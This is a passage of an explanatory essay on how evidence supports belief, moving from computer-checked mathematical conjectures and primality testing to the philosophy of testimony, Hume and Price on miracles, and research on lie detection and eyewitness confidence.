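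Twelve trillion zeros is also a smaller sample than it sounds, because irregularities in the zeros' positions grow very slowly with height. Their typical size grows with the square root of log log of the height, and log log of 3 × 10¹² is only about 3.4. If the Riemann hypothesis fails because of a rare, large irregularity, the first failure could easily lie far beyond the heights that have been checked. Weil's theorem is less open to this worry, because it covers every curve of the relevant kind.

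### Two patterns that broke

In 1919 Pólya conjectured that, up to any limit above 1, at least half the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. He checked this up to about 1,500, and later calculations extended the check to several hundred thousand. C. Brian Haselgrove disproved the conjecture in 1958, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka found that it first fails at 906,150,257.

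A formula splits the number of even counts up to *n* minus the number of odd counts into a steady part, about −0.68√*n*, and a set of waves, one for each pair of zeros of the zeta function. The odd counts stayed ahead for so long because the steady part keeps them ahead unless many waves peak together. Near 906 million, the steady part is about −20,600, and the waves just overcome it, giving the even counts a lead of at most 829.

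In 1897 Franz Mertens made a conjecture about the whole numbers from 1 to *n* that are not divisible by a square larger than 1. He conjectured that the number of them with an even number of prime factors and the number with an odd number never differ by more than √*n*. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved this in 1985 by showing that the difference exceeds 1.06√*n* for infinitely many *n*, although they did not find a particular *n* for which it does. A search that Greg Hurst published in 2018 found no exception to the conjecture up to 10¹⁶.

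A heuristic model would have been a better guide than the checked cases. If the pluses and minuses behaved like coin tosses, the total would usually be around √*n* in size and would sometimes exceed it, which correctly counts against the Mertens conjecture. The model also predicts that the total eventually stays below *n* raised to any fixed power greater than ½, a claim equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Specialists expect the ratio of the total to √*n* to grow only with a power of log log log *n*, which is still about 1.3 at 10¹⁶, so the checked cases were misleading.

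### Speed limits that fell in October 2026

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, so ten times as many numbers take a hundred times as long. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every two places in a network of *n* places, and textbook methods take about *n*³ steps. The 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses were that no method could lower either exponent, even slightly. In February 2026, Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues still called the 3SUM hypothesis a "long-standing barrier" in *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*.

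The main evidence was that decades of work had improved on the textbook speed only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of *n*. Researchers had also built *reductions*, which turn a fast method for one problem into a fast method for another, so failures on dozens of other problems seemed to count as evidence too. For some restricted kinds of program, they had proved that the textbook speed was the best possible.

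Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both hypotheses with methods that take about *n*^1.9992 and *n*^2.9995 steps. Claude discovered the central algorithm, which they then simplified and strengthened. It multiplies two long, thin tables of numbers and calculates only the entries of the answer that the problem needs, in fewer steps than writing out the whole answer would take. Existing reductions then turned it into faster methods for 3SUM and shortest paths. Its main ingredients are an algorithm by Don Coppersmith and an identity by Arnold Schönhage, both from the early 1980s. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried similar approaches with other identities, without success.

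The failures were less independent than they looked, because problems that reduce to one another are nearly the same problem and people kept trying the same techniques on them. There had also been signs that the claim might be false. The proofs about restricted programs stopped working if each step could compare six of the numbers at once instead of three. Researchers had also known since 2016 that, given a suitable hint, a program can confirm either answer to 3SUM in about *n*^1.5 steps.

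Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, according to which the time needed to solve 3SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each on three yes-or-no variables, can all hold at once. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many conclusions drawn from the refuted hypothesis survive with a tiny change in the exponent, if a weaker hypothesis from 1990 is true. The new method is useless in practice, because algorithms of its type gain nothing on general 3SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, according to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026). Decades of failure to find a faster method were good evidence that nobody would soon find a usable one, but much weaker evidence that none existed.

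People have already been wrong once about how fast multiplication can be. *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers* (Murtagh, 2026) describes how, for millennia, people thought nothing was faster than the method children learn at school, which takes about *n*² steps for numbers with *n* digits. In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba found a faster method, which replaces four multiplications with three. For 23 × 45, the three are 2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 5 = 15 and (2 + 3) × (4 + 5) = 45. Then 45 − 8 − 15 = 22, and the answer is 800 + 220 + 15 = 1,035. Splitting longer numbers in the same way repeatedly reduces the number of steps to about *n*^1.585.

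Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen published a method for multiplying two *n*-digit numbers in about *n* log *n* log log *n* steps in 1971, and David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published one that takes about *n* log *n* steps in 2021. Most experts thought the number of steps could not grow more slowly than *n* log *n*. The evidence was that successive records had approached *n* log *n*, and that all of these methods relied on the fast Fourier transform, which itself takes about *n* log *n* steps. Peyman Afshani and colleagues had also proved in 2019 that a standard conjecture about sending data through networks implies this lower bound for circuits.

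OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026 included a method for multiplying integers in about *n*(log *n*)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is 2⁻¹⁸². Many of the other results were astonishing, but Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, remarks that most of them "were at least supposed to be true", unlike this one. Harvey adds that the improvement over *n* log *n* is enormous by the field's standards despite the tiny ε, because any positive power of log *n* eventually outgrows the factors that earlier records saved. According to the tracking site Big O Speedrun, people had raised ε to about 0.0015 by 11 October.

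The supposed lower bound for the Fourier transform was also wrong. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that, in the standard model, the transform needs *n* times the square root of log *n* operations, up to smaller factors. By the theorem of Afshani and colleagues, the conjecture about networks must then be false as well. These beliefs had seemed to support one another, but none of them had been proved.

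### Testing whether a number is prime

For some mathematical claims, people can calculate how likely the evidence is to mislead them. The Miller–Rabin test, which Michael Rabin published in 1980 using an idea of Gary Miller's, checks whether an odd number *n* is prime:

1. Halve *n* − 1 until the result is odd, and call that result *d*.
2. Choose a number *a* at random from 1 to *n* − 1, and find the remainder when *n* divides *a* to the power *d*.
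3. If the remainder is 1 or *n* − 1, then *n* passes the round.
4. Otherwise keep squaring the remainder, dividing by *n* each time, for one squaring fewer than the number of halvings. If *n* − 1 appears, *n* passes. If it doesn't, *n* is composite, meaning that it has smaller factors.

A prime passes every round, but a composite number can pass some of them. For example, 91 is composite because it is 7 × 13. Half of 90 is 45, which is odd, so *d* is 45 and no squaring is needed. If *a* is 2, dividing 2⁴⁵ by 91 leaves a remainder of 57, which shows that 91 is composite. But if *a* is 10, then 91 passes, because 10³ is one less than a multiple of 91, and so 10⁴⁵ is too. In all, 91 passes for 18 of the 90 possible choices of *a*.

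Rabin proved that at most a quarter of the choices let any composite number through. The chance that it passes 20 independent rounds is therefore at most

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{20} \approx 9 \times 10^{-13}$$

or about 9 in 10¹³. As with the medical test, the probability that a number which has passed is composite also depends on the prior odds, and so on where the number came from. Among odd numbers with 300 digits, about one in 345 is prime, so if somebody picks one at random, the prior odds that it is prime are 1 to 344. Passing 20 rounds has a likelihood ratio of at least 4²⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹², which raises the odds to about 3 billion to 1. The chance that the number is composite is then at most about 3 in 10¹⁰, which is tiny but more than 300 times the first figure. If the person had made the number by multiplying two others, its prior probability of being prime would be zero,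 and no run of passes could change that.

### Whether such a result should count like a proof

A mathematician who published "*n* is prime" after 20 passes of the primality test would not have proved a theorem by the profession's standards. The philosopher Don Fallis argued in 1997 that there is no good epistemic reason to accept proofs but reject probabilistic tests. He concluded that each feature that might justify the distinction is also missing from some proofs that mathematicians accept. Long proofs, for example, don't provide certainty. In the earlier invented calculation, a proof approved by three independent referees still had a 0.5% chance of containing a mistake, which is millions of times the risk in the primality test.

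Kenny Easwaran replied in 2009 that probabilistic tests lack *transferability*. An argument is transferable if an expert can become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps. Suppose somebody reports that 91 passed the test with *a* equal to 9, 10 and 12. A reader can redo all three calculations and find them correct, but 91 is composite. The report is evidence only if that person chose the numbers at random and didn't leave out any failures, and the reader has to take their word for that.

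Fallis accepted in 2011 that mathematicians have shared goals as well as individual ones, but denied that transferability explains why they completely reject probabilistic tests. A reader can run 20 new rounds. An author could also announce *n* and then choose *a* with the numbers from a later lottery draw, which would remove most of the need for trust. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis isn't transferable in Easwaran's sense either, since nobody has considered all its steps.

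Easwaran seems to have found a good reason for journals to prefer proofs, since a published proof contains the evidence for its conclusion. That doesn't make it unreasonable for the person who ran the test to be extremely confident, or show that a proof would have made them more confident.

### Giving a theorem a probability below 1

All these estimates break a rule of standard probability theory, which gives every logical truth a probability of 1. A claim must also be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so anyone certain of the axioms of mathematics must be certain of every theorem. Philosophers call this requirement *logical omniscience*. Under it, the Riemann hypothesis and every result of Platt and Trudgian's calculation had a probability of 1 before they started work, so the calculation could not have been evidence of anything.

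Ian Hacking proposed weaker rules of probability in 1967. The usual argument for the standard rules is that someone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. But a person who doesn't know that a statement is a theorem can't see that a bet against it is certain to lose. Hacking therefore applied the rules only to the logical connections a person knows about. Your probabilities for two mutually exclusive claims may add up to more than 1 until you learn that the claims exclude each other. This makes it reasonable to doubt an unproved theorem, but Hacking's rules put little limit on how much, so someone 99% sure of the Mertens conjecture and someone 1% sure of it could both have been following them.

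*Logical induction* sets a more demanding standard. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement on a given day is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. A separate process slowly proves theorems one by one.

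The traders in this market are computer programs whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A trader *exploits* the reasoner if, across the outcomes the theorem-prover has not yet ruled out, the trader's possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no such trader exploits it. For example, suppose the reasoner always prices shares at 20 cents in statements of the form "this digit of π is a 7", for digits too far along to calculate in time. If a tenth of those digits are 7s and no quick program can predict which, a trader could sell the shares every day and make an average of about 10 cents on each. A logical inductor must therefore lower its prices towards 10 cents.

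*Logical Induction* (2016) contains a proof that a program can meet this standard. The prices it assigns to claims converge, and their limits obey the ordinary laws of probability. If a fast program can generate a list of theorems, the reasoner learns to price them near $1 as they come up, even if finding the proofs would take far longer. Similarly, a number theorist can become confident about a family of equations from experience and usually be right.

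The known method is far too slow to use. Each day the program has to simulate more traders and search for prices that none of them can beat, considering every combination of truth values the theorem-prover has not excluded. Fifty unrelated statements have 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations.

The guarantees also concern only the long run. A logical inductor could have priced the Riemann hypothesis at one cent for its first trillion days, because a trader can make only a limited profit in that time. To judge how much checking twelve trillion zeros should raise confidence in the hypothesis, one still has to estimate how likely the hypothesis would have been to pass that check if it were false.

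## When another person's word justifies belief

Almost everyone who knows that computers have checked twelve trillion zeros of the zeta function knows it because somebody said so. Philosophers call this learning from *testimony*. Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, uses the word for any serious assertion meant to inform, whatever the subject, and not only for a witness's statement in court. A hearer learns from testimony by going from "she said that the shop is open" to "the shop is open". If a man says hoarsely that he feels fine, someone who believes him relies on his testimony, but someone who concludes from his voice that he has a cold is treating the sound of it as evidence.

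Philosophers disagree about what entitles a hearer to believe what a speaker says. *Reductionists* say that the hearer needs evidence that the speaker is reliable, and that this evidence comes from perception, memory and inference. On this view, testimony can still strongly support a belief, but all of that support comes from those other sources. *Non-reductionists* say that the hearer may believe the speaker by default, unless there is a defeater, such as a sign that the speaker is lying.

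### Hume's appeal to experience

Hume wrote in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* that trust in witnesses comes from "no other principle than our observation of the veracity of human testimony". He saw no necessary connection between a report and a fact, so people have to learn from experience that the two usually go together. They find that most people have fairly good memories, are inclined to tell the truth and feel ashamed when caught lying. Confidence in a report should vary with that experience, and it should fall when witnesses contradict one another, have an interest in the matter, hesitate or insist too forcefully.

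The Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected in 1992 that "our observation" in Hume's argument can mean two things. If it means the observations of mankind, each person knows about nearly all of them through testimony, so the argument relies on the source it is supposed to support. If it means what one person has observed, there is far too little of it to support the argument. Most people have never seen blood circulate or checked a date in ancient history for themselves. Asking other people doesn't help, because someone who checks Alice's word against Bill's must then check Bill's against somebody else's.

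Coady also pointed out that if people had to discover that reports match the facts, they might have discovered that reports never do. He imagined a community of Martians whose reports are always false. Nobody could work out what these Martians' words meant, because people learn that a word means "tree" by noticing that speakers use it for trees. A language therefore requires some match between reports and facts. This is a good reason to deny that testimony as a whole could have turned out worthless, but it guarantees truth only about things like trees, since people could share a language while most of what they said about medicine was false.

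### Reid's two principles

Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary and critic of Hume, thought that people trust others by nature rather than from experience. His *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) describes two complementary natural tendencies. The principle of *veracity* is the tendency to say what we really think, and even great liars tell the truth far more often than they lie. The principle of *credulity* is the tendency to believe what others tell us. Reid argued that if credulity came from experience, it would be weakest in small children and grow as they learned. But small children believe nearly everything, and experience teaches them to doubt.

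That argument is about where trust comes from, and a tendency can be natural without being reasonable. Reid therefore also compared testimony with the senses. People trust their eyes before they have any evidence that eyes are reliable, and few people think this unreasonable. Anyone who accepts perception but not testimony as a basic source of justification has to say how the two differ. Perhaps the best answer is that speakers, unlike eyes, can have a motive to mislead. This is a reason for hearers to be more careful with speakers, but it doesn't show that they should start with no trust.

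### Fricker's local reductionism

Elizabeth Fricker agrees with Coady that nobody could show, without relying on testimony, that testimony in general is reliable. But she thinks a hearer needs only good grounds for trusting a particular speaker about a particular claim, and argues that hearers often have them. Philosophers call this view *local* reductionism.

Fricker defines a speaker as trustworthy about a statement if the speaker is sincere in making it and competent about it, where competence means that the statement would be true if the speaker sincerely asserted it. She worded this so that knowing that people are trustworthy requires knowing something about them. Under the simpler condition "either the speaker doesn't say it, or it is true", anyone who already knew that a shop was open would count as knowing that the speaker was trustworthy about it, even if they knew nothing about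 the speaker.

A good track record is one reason to trust somebody, but Fricker thinks understanding the speaker is a better one. People can believe a notorious exaggerator about what he had for breakfast, and an honest friend may be wrong about a quarrel she took part in. Richard Price, a Welsh minister and mathematician, made a similar point against Hume in a dissertation from the 1760s, which Earman reprints in *Hume's Abject Failure*. Price wrote that a single conversation can convince us of a man's integrity, even if we have never checked anything he said.

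Fricker holds that hearers may assume, without investigating, that a speaker is sincere, and that she is competent on everyday matters such as her own name, as long as they stay alert for signs to the contrary. On harder subjects they need to know something about the speaker. This relies on people noticing such signs, and experiments suggest that most are bad at spotting lies.

Fricker also addresses a narrower question than Hume does. People learn much of what they know about motives and quarrels from others, and Fricker accepts that testimony helped to build the beliefs hearers use to judge speakers. She shows how a hearer can use those beliefs to justify accepting a particular piece of testimony, but this doesn't show that testimony adds nothing to what observation provides.

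### Burge's acceptance principle

Tyler Burge defended a modern version of Reid's view. His *acceptance principle* is that people are entitled to accept anything intelligible that somebody presents to them as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham 2016) separates three claims in Burge's work: that this principle is true, that it has a basis in the nature of reason, and that some beliefs from testimony are justified a priori.

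Burge tries to base the acceptance principle on reason. He argues that an intelligible message is a sign that it came from a rational being, and reason aims at truth, so without evidence to the contrary, the message is also a sign of truth. But lying can be rational too. Burge replies that people need a special motive to lie. "Lying for the fun of it is a form of craziness", he writes (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). However, how often people have such a motive seems to be a fact about human social life, which reasoning alone can't reveal. Graham grants the acceptance principle but concludes that Burge hasn't given it an a priori basis.

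Burge later gave up the claim that beliefs from testimony, such as Ben's about the stop sign, can be justified a priori. According to Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, by 2011 Burge thought that the warrant people get from testimony is always empirical, but he kept the acceptance principle. So testimony can be an empirical source and still be a basic one, as most people think eyesight is.

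### Gullibility and small children

Fricker calls a right to trust speakers without assessing them "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". Jennifer Lackey, an American philosopher, gives an example in which someone sees aliens drop a notebook. It seems to be in English and says that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The reader has no evidence that this is false, but believing it would be irrational.

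A non-reductionist can reply that the reader does have a defeater, because nobody knows whether aliens use these words as English speakers do, or whether the notebook is a novel. But if ignorance about the speaker is enough to defeat the default justification for believing testimony, hearers need to know something about speakers after all.

Cases involving human strangers are less decisive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists background evidence that any adult has, such as that people act on what they hear and so notice when it is wrong, that lying is usually riskier than honesty, and that speakers know hearers will reject implausible stories. Because everyone who can hold a conversation has evidence like this, a traveller who believes a stranger's directions never relies on the default alone.

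A three-year-old believes what her parents tell her about the names of animals, but she hasn't lived long enough to check that they are usually right. If she needs reasons for trusting them, none of these beliefs is justified. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Cognition through Understanding* explains Burge's answer that some warrant, which he calls *entitlement*, doesn't depend on the believer having reasons.

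Fricker describes a stage of "simple trust", in which children can't yet conceive that what a speaker says may be false. She thinks that someone at this stage can't properly defend a belief. In 1995 she defended a mixed view, that children may trust by default while they are developing, but adults need reasons. This seems sensible, since an adult can notice signs of deceit that a toddler would miss. But Fricker concedes a lot to non-reductionists here, because adults' reasons rest partly on what they learned as children.

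### The debate in India

Indian philosophers argued about the same step more than a thousand years before Hume. They debated how many sources of knowledge there are, and the Nyāya school counted testimony as a separate one, alongside perception and inference. Its founding text, the *Nyāya-sūtra*, defines testimony as the instruction of a reliable person. Vātsyāyana, an early commentator, explained that such a person knows the matter directly and wants to pass it on, and that both sages and foreigners can qualify.

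The Vaiśeṣika school, which agreed with Nyāya about much else, classed testimony as inference. On its view, a hearer infers a fact from a reliable person's words, just as someone who sees smoke on a hill infers that there is fire. The Buddhist philosopher Dignāga also accepted only perception and inference as sources of knowledge. His successor Dharmakīrti added that words are a sign only of what the speaker wants to say, because nothing connects them to the things they are about.

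Nyāya writers replied that smoke and fire have a natural connection, whereas words have their meanings by convention, so understanding a sentence is unlike reading a natural sign. This is a good account of how people understand what someone has said, but a reductionist can accept it and still ask why they should believe what was said.

Fricker suggests that the Nyāya position can be interpreted as a presumptive right to trust any speaker. But the *Nyāya-sūtra* also requires that the speaker actually be reliable, which leaves open how much the hearer must know about the speaker.

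### Passing knowledge on and creating it

Many philosophers have compared testimony with memory. Malmgren, in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, quotes Burge's account of a purely preservative process, which "adds no force to a justification or entitlement". If testimony works like this, a hearer can't learn something from a speaker who doesn't know it, just as nobody can remember something they never learned.

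Lackey's best-known counterexample involves Stella, a teacher who believes in creationism for religious reasons. She recognises that the scientific evidence is against her and thinks teachers should teach what the evidence supports. After careful reading, she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The pupils believe this and seem to know it, but Stella doesn't even believe it.

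Defenders of the memory comparison reply that the scientists Stella read did know, so the knowledge was passed on through her. This reply does not apply to a variant in which Stella digs up a fossil, correctly works out what evolutionary theory implies about it, and teaches that to her class while still disbelieving it. Here, nobody knew it before her pupils did. A speaker's statements are usually reliable because of her beliefs, but Stella's are reliable because of her professional standards. The important question for the hearer is whether she would have said it if it were false.

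A claim can also lose support as people pass it on. If each retelling has a 1% chance of spoiling a story, there is about an even chance that it survives 70 retellings intact. In 1699 John Craig used a calculation of this kind to date the Second Coming, assuming that Christ would return before the evidence of the Gospels ran out. Hume replied in his *Treatise* that the links in the chain of transmission are all of one kind and depend on the accuracy of printers and copyists. Scholars can also compare copies, which they can't do with a story passed on only by word of mouth.

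### Evidence and assurance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Immanuel Kant. A man who packs a suitcase in front of a friend, though he has no plan to travel, deliberately gives the friend misleading evidence. If he instead says "I am leaving town," he also invites the friend to believe him and takes responsibility for the truth of what he says.

Richard Moran argued in 2005 that this responsibility distinguishes testimony from other evidence. On his *assurance view*, a speaker who tells someone something offers a guarantee, much as someone making a promise does, and this guarantee gives the hearer a reason to believe what was said. The view explains why the friend can complain that the man lied, and why a hearer asked to defend a belief may refer the questioner to the speaker.

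Lackey objects that an eavesdropper gets no guarantee from the speaker but seems to have as good a reason to believe her as the intended hearer does. A guarantee from somebody who is usually wrong also gives little reason for belief. So Moran seems to have explained what speakers owe their hearers better than why hearers should believe them. But people who know that others will hold them responsible have a reason to be careful, so a guarantee can make a statement more likely to be true, and an eavesdropper benefits from that too.

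### How much one witness's word is worth

Suppose a witness reports an event. Let *p* be the prior probability of the event, *h* the probability that she would report it if it had happened, and *f* the probability that she would report it if it hadn't. Her report could have come about in two ways. Either the event happened and she reported it, which has probability *ph*, or it didn't happen and she reported it anyway, which has probability (1 − *p*)*f*. The probability that the event happened, given her report, is the first of these as a share of the total:

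$$P(\text{event} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{ph}{ph + (1-p)f}$$

This is Bayes' rule again, with *h*/*f* as the likelihood ratio. Reductionists and non-reductionists can both use it, because they disagree only about whether a hearer needs evidence before assuming that *h* is much larger than *f*.

If a witness is right 99% of the time and an event has a prior probability of one in a million, her report that it happened raises its probability to only about 1 in 10,000. In 100 million such cases, the event would happen 100 times, and she would report it 99 times. In the other 99,999,900 cases, she would wrongly report it 1% of the time, or 999,999 times. So only 99 of her 1,000,098 reports that it happened would be true.

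Now suppose that a lottery has a million numbers, and a newspaper that is right 99% of the time reports that 527,304 has won. The prior probability that this number would win was also one in a million. In 100 million draws, it would win 100 times, and the newspaper would correctly report it 99 times. The newspaper would get 999,999 of the other draws wrong, but if its mistakes are spread evenly over the 999,999 wrong numbers, it would print 527,304 by mistake only once. The report is therefore 99% likely to be true.

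The prior probability and the error rate are the same in both cases, but *f* is 1 in 100 for the witness and about 1 in 100 million for the newspaper. Testimony to an improbable event can still be strong if a mistake or a lie would rarely have produced that particular report.

Earman traces this contrast to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 considered a witness who is wrong one time in ten. If she says number 79 came out of an urn of 1,000 numbers, there is a 90% chance that she is right. But if the urn holds 999 black balls and one white one, and she says the white ball came out, the chance that she is right is less than 1%, because every mistake about a black ball produces the report "white".

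A motive has a similar effect. Laplace supposed that the witness has bet on 79 and names it in one in nine of her lies. The chance that 79 came out then falls from 90% to 7.5%.

### Hume on miracles and Price's reply

Hume called a miracle a violation of the laws of nature. He argued that uniform experience supports those laws, so it is as complete a proof against any miracle as experience can provide. He concluded that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous. If someone says that a dead man came back to life, we should ask whether it is more likely that this person is lying or mistaken, or that it happened.

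In the formula, a reported event is more likely than not exactly when *ph* is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*. Hume's maxim can be interpreted this way, which makes it correct but nearly trivial. George Campbell, a Scottish minister, complained in 1762 that if "miraculous" just means "improbable" in the maxim, Hume had made a truism sound important. Hume also wanted to subtract the weaker evidence from the stronger after comparing them. Earman objects that this counts the same evidence twice, since the probability already takes both sides into account.

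Price argued that testimony does not always lose force when the event it reports is improbable. He imagined a newspaper that is right two times out of three and prints nine unusual stories, such as a death by lightning or a birth of triplets. Someone who rejected all nine because such events are rarer than newspaper errors would be treating the paper as if it were never right. Price also pointed out that people believe the lottery results they read, although the odds against any particular result are enormous.

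Both examples are sound, but they show less than Price thought. His two-thirds is the proportion of the paper's unusual stories that are true, so it already accounts for how rare such events are and shouldn't be reduced for rarity again. A witness's 99% accuracy at recognising what she sees doesn't account for rarity, so it still has to be combined with the event's prior probability.

Price overlooked this when he claimed that a witness who is wrong one time in ten gives the same support to any report, however improbable the event. One of his examples was drawing the only black ball from a heap of 100. In 1,000 draws, the black ball would come out 10 times, and the witness would report 9 of them. She would also mistake 99 of the 990 white balls for black. Only 9 of her 108 reports of a black ball would therefore be true, or one in twelve, whereas Price thought nine in ten would be.

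Whether a miracle is more like the lottery or the heap of balls depends on the case. If witnesses' mistakes vary widely, few will produce any particular story. But if people want to hear that a man walked on water, lies and mistakes will tend to produce that story, as with the witness who bet on 79. Price understood this effect of motives, noting that people would readily believe that number 1,500 came first in a lottery but would hesitate if told it was number 1, which is just as likely but makes a better story.

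Earman distinguishes two conclusions that Hume might have drawn. The first is that for any fallible witness, some story is too improbable to believe on that witness's word, which is true in cases like the heap of balls. The second is that some stories are so improbable that no possible witness could make them credible. This is false if the story has a prior probability above zero, because a witness with a low enough *f* could make it credible. For an event with odds of a million to one against it, *f* would have to be below about one in a million. That would be hard for one person to achieve, though several independent witnesses might manage it together.

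In early editions of his essay, Hume wrote that no testimony for a miracle "can ever possibly amount to" a probability. In 1768, the year after Price's dissertation appeared, he changed this to "has ever amounted to", though nobody knows whether Price was the reason. The revised claim is about history, and Hume supports it by arguing that no miracle has ever had enough witnesses of unquestioned good sense, education and integrity.

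Hume and Price also disagreed about a prince from a hot country who refused to believe that water turns solid in the cold. Hume thought the prince was right to demand very strong testimony, though he admitted that the prince had no experience of how water behaves in the cold. Price blamed the prince's disbelief on ignorance. Price seems to be right, because a lifetime of warm weather is very weak evidence about ice, so the prince should have given the existence of ice a much higher prior probability.

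## How reliable testimony is in practice

Hume and Price had no measurements of *f*, the probability that a witness reports something that didn't happen, but psychologists have since measured parts of it. False reports come from people who are lying, mistaken, or repeating someone else's lie or mistake, and hearers guard against some of these much better than others.

### Spotting lies

In a typical lie-detection experiment, strangers judge whether people are lying or telling the truth. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 reports of such experiments, with 24,483 judges. Each judge usually assessed about 16 statements of roughly a minute each, half of them lies, without training or equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified about 61% of the truths and 48% of the lies. Accuracy varied little between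 studies, and the most successful group averaged 73%.

The judgement "this is true" is therefore very weak evidence. Its likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{P(\text{judged true} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{judged true} \mid \text{lie})} = \frac{0.613}{0.525} \approx 1.17$$

compared with 9 for the medical test described earlier. Suppose somebody hears 1,000 statements, of which 900 are true. If they believe everything, they will be right 900 times. If they are as good as the average judge and follow their impressions, they will be right about 600 times, and 88% of the statements they dismiss as lies will be true.

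People may fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars give few signs to find. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tests both explanations. Honest people can also look dishonest. Bond and DePaulo found that speakers seem more deceptive when they have a strong motive to be believed, as an innocent person on trial does.

These experiments leave out the ways people usually catch liars. In 2002 Hee Sun Park, Timothy Levine and colleagues asked 202 students to remember a time they had discovered a lie. Most had learned of it from other people or from physical evidence, often days or months later. Fewer than 2% had relied only on how the liar spoke and behaved at the time.

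### Trusting by default

Levine, an American communication researcher, calls his account of these results *truth-default theory*. It holds that people are honest unless they have a reason not to be, and that hearers believe them unless something triggers suspicion. Usually it doesn't occur to hearers that a speaker might be lying. Levine first regarded this tendency to believe as lazy thinking, but came to see it as useful, because communication depends on it and most people are honest most of the time.

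Surveys of lying support the second reason. For *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, Serota, Levine and Boster (2010) asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. Sixty percent said none, and 5% told almost half of all the lies. In a later study, more than 630 people kept a diary of their lies for three months and recorded 116,336, or about two per person per day. UAB News (2021) reports that three-quarters of the participants usually told zero to two a day, while about 6% averaged more than six. *A few prolific liars in Japan* replicates the pattern in another culture.

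All these figures depend on people reporting their own lies honestly. Serota and Levine (2014) address this worry by citing an experiment in which self-reported lying correlated with other measures of lying. That correlation makes it more likely that the surveys correctly identify frequent liars, but the surveys could still undercount lies.

Suspicion doesn't generally seem to be a better policy than trust. According to *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021), suspicious people catch more lies but also reject more truths, so they are no more accurate overall. In a large replication described in *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, trusting people believed more statements but were no worse at telling truths from lies.

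Default trust works because lies are rare, so it should work less well where they are common. Most people lie when the truth would cause them a problem, so the average number of lies people tell in 24 hours is a poor guide to whether somebody selling a car with a faulty gearbox is honest. A speaker's record is also informative, because few people lie often and someone caught in several lies is probably one of them. Watching a speaker's face does almost nothing to reveal lies, but hearers can meet Fricker's requirement to stay alert for signs of insincerity by asking what the speaker stands to gain and checking the story against other facts.

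### Eyewitnesses and their confidence

An honest witness can still be wrong. By 2016, DNA tests had overturned 349 wrongful convictions in the United States, and mistaken identification had contributed to more than 70% of them (Wixted and Wells, 2017, *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*). The 70% figure is not an error rate for eyewitnesses, because the sample contains only wrongful convictions.

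One of these cases shows how a weak report can come to look strong. Jennifer Thompson hesitated for nearly five minutes over a set of photographs before saying of Ronald Cotton, "I think this is the guy." The police then gave her feedback that confirmed her choice. At the trial in 1985 she confidently identified Cotton as the man who had raped her, and he spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. Her confidence at the trial came partly from what the police had told her, so it wasn't further evidence from her memory.

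In a photo lineup, a witness sees the suspect along with at least five "fillers", similar-looking people the police know are innocent. Wixted and Wells argue that a witness's confidence is highly informative about whether the identification is correct if the lineup is fair, it is the first test of the witness's memory, the officer running it doesn't influence the witness, and someone records the witness's confidence immediately.

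Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, used data from an experiment on 6,230 people to test how a witness's confidence relates to accuracy. Participants watched a mock crime from a simulated distance of 10 to 210 feet, then viewed a lineup that did not always include the culprit. When they picked the suspect with at least 90% confidence, they were right about 97% of the time. The counts imply accuracy of roughly 90% at medium confidence and 80% at low confidence. These figures assume that half of the lineups contain the culprit, and they exclude picks of fillers, which the police would know were wrong.

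The same paper compares this experiment with a study of 348 witnesses in Houston, most of them to armed robberies. Nobody knew for certain which Houston suspects were guilty, so Wixted and Mickes used a statistical model to estimate the witnesses' accuracy. If half of the lineups contained the culprit, confident witnesses would also be right about 97% of the time, but Wixted and Mickes estimated from the model that only 35% of the lineups did. An accuracy of 97% at even odds means a likelihood ratio of about 32, which turns prior odds of 35 to 65 into about 17 to 1. A confident identification in Houston would therefore be right about 95% of the time.

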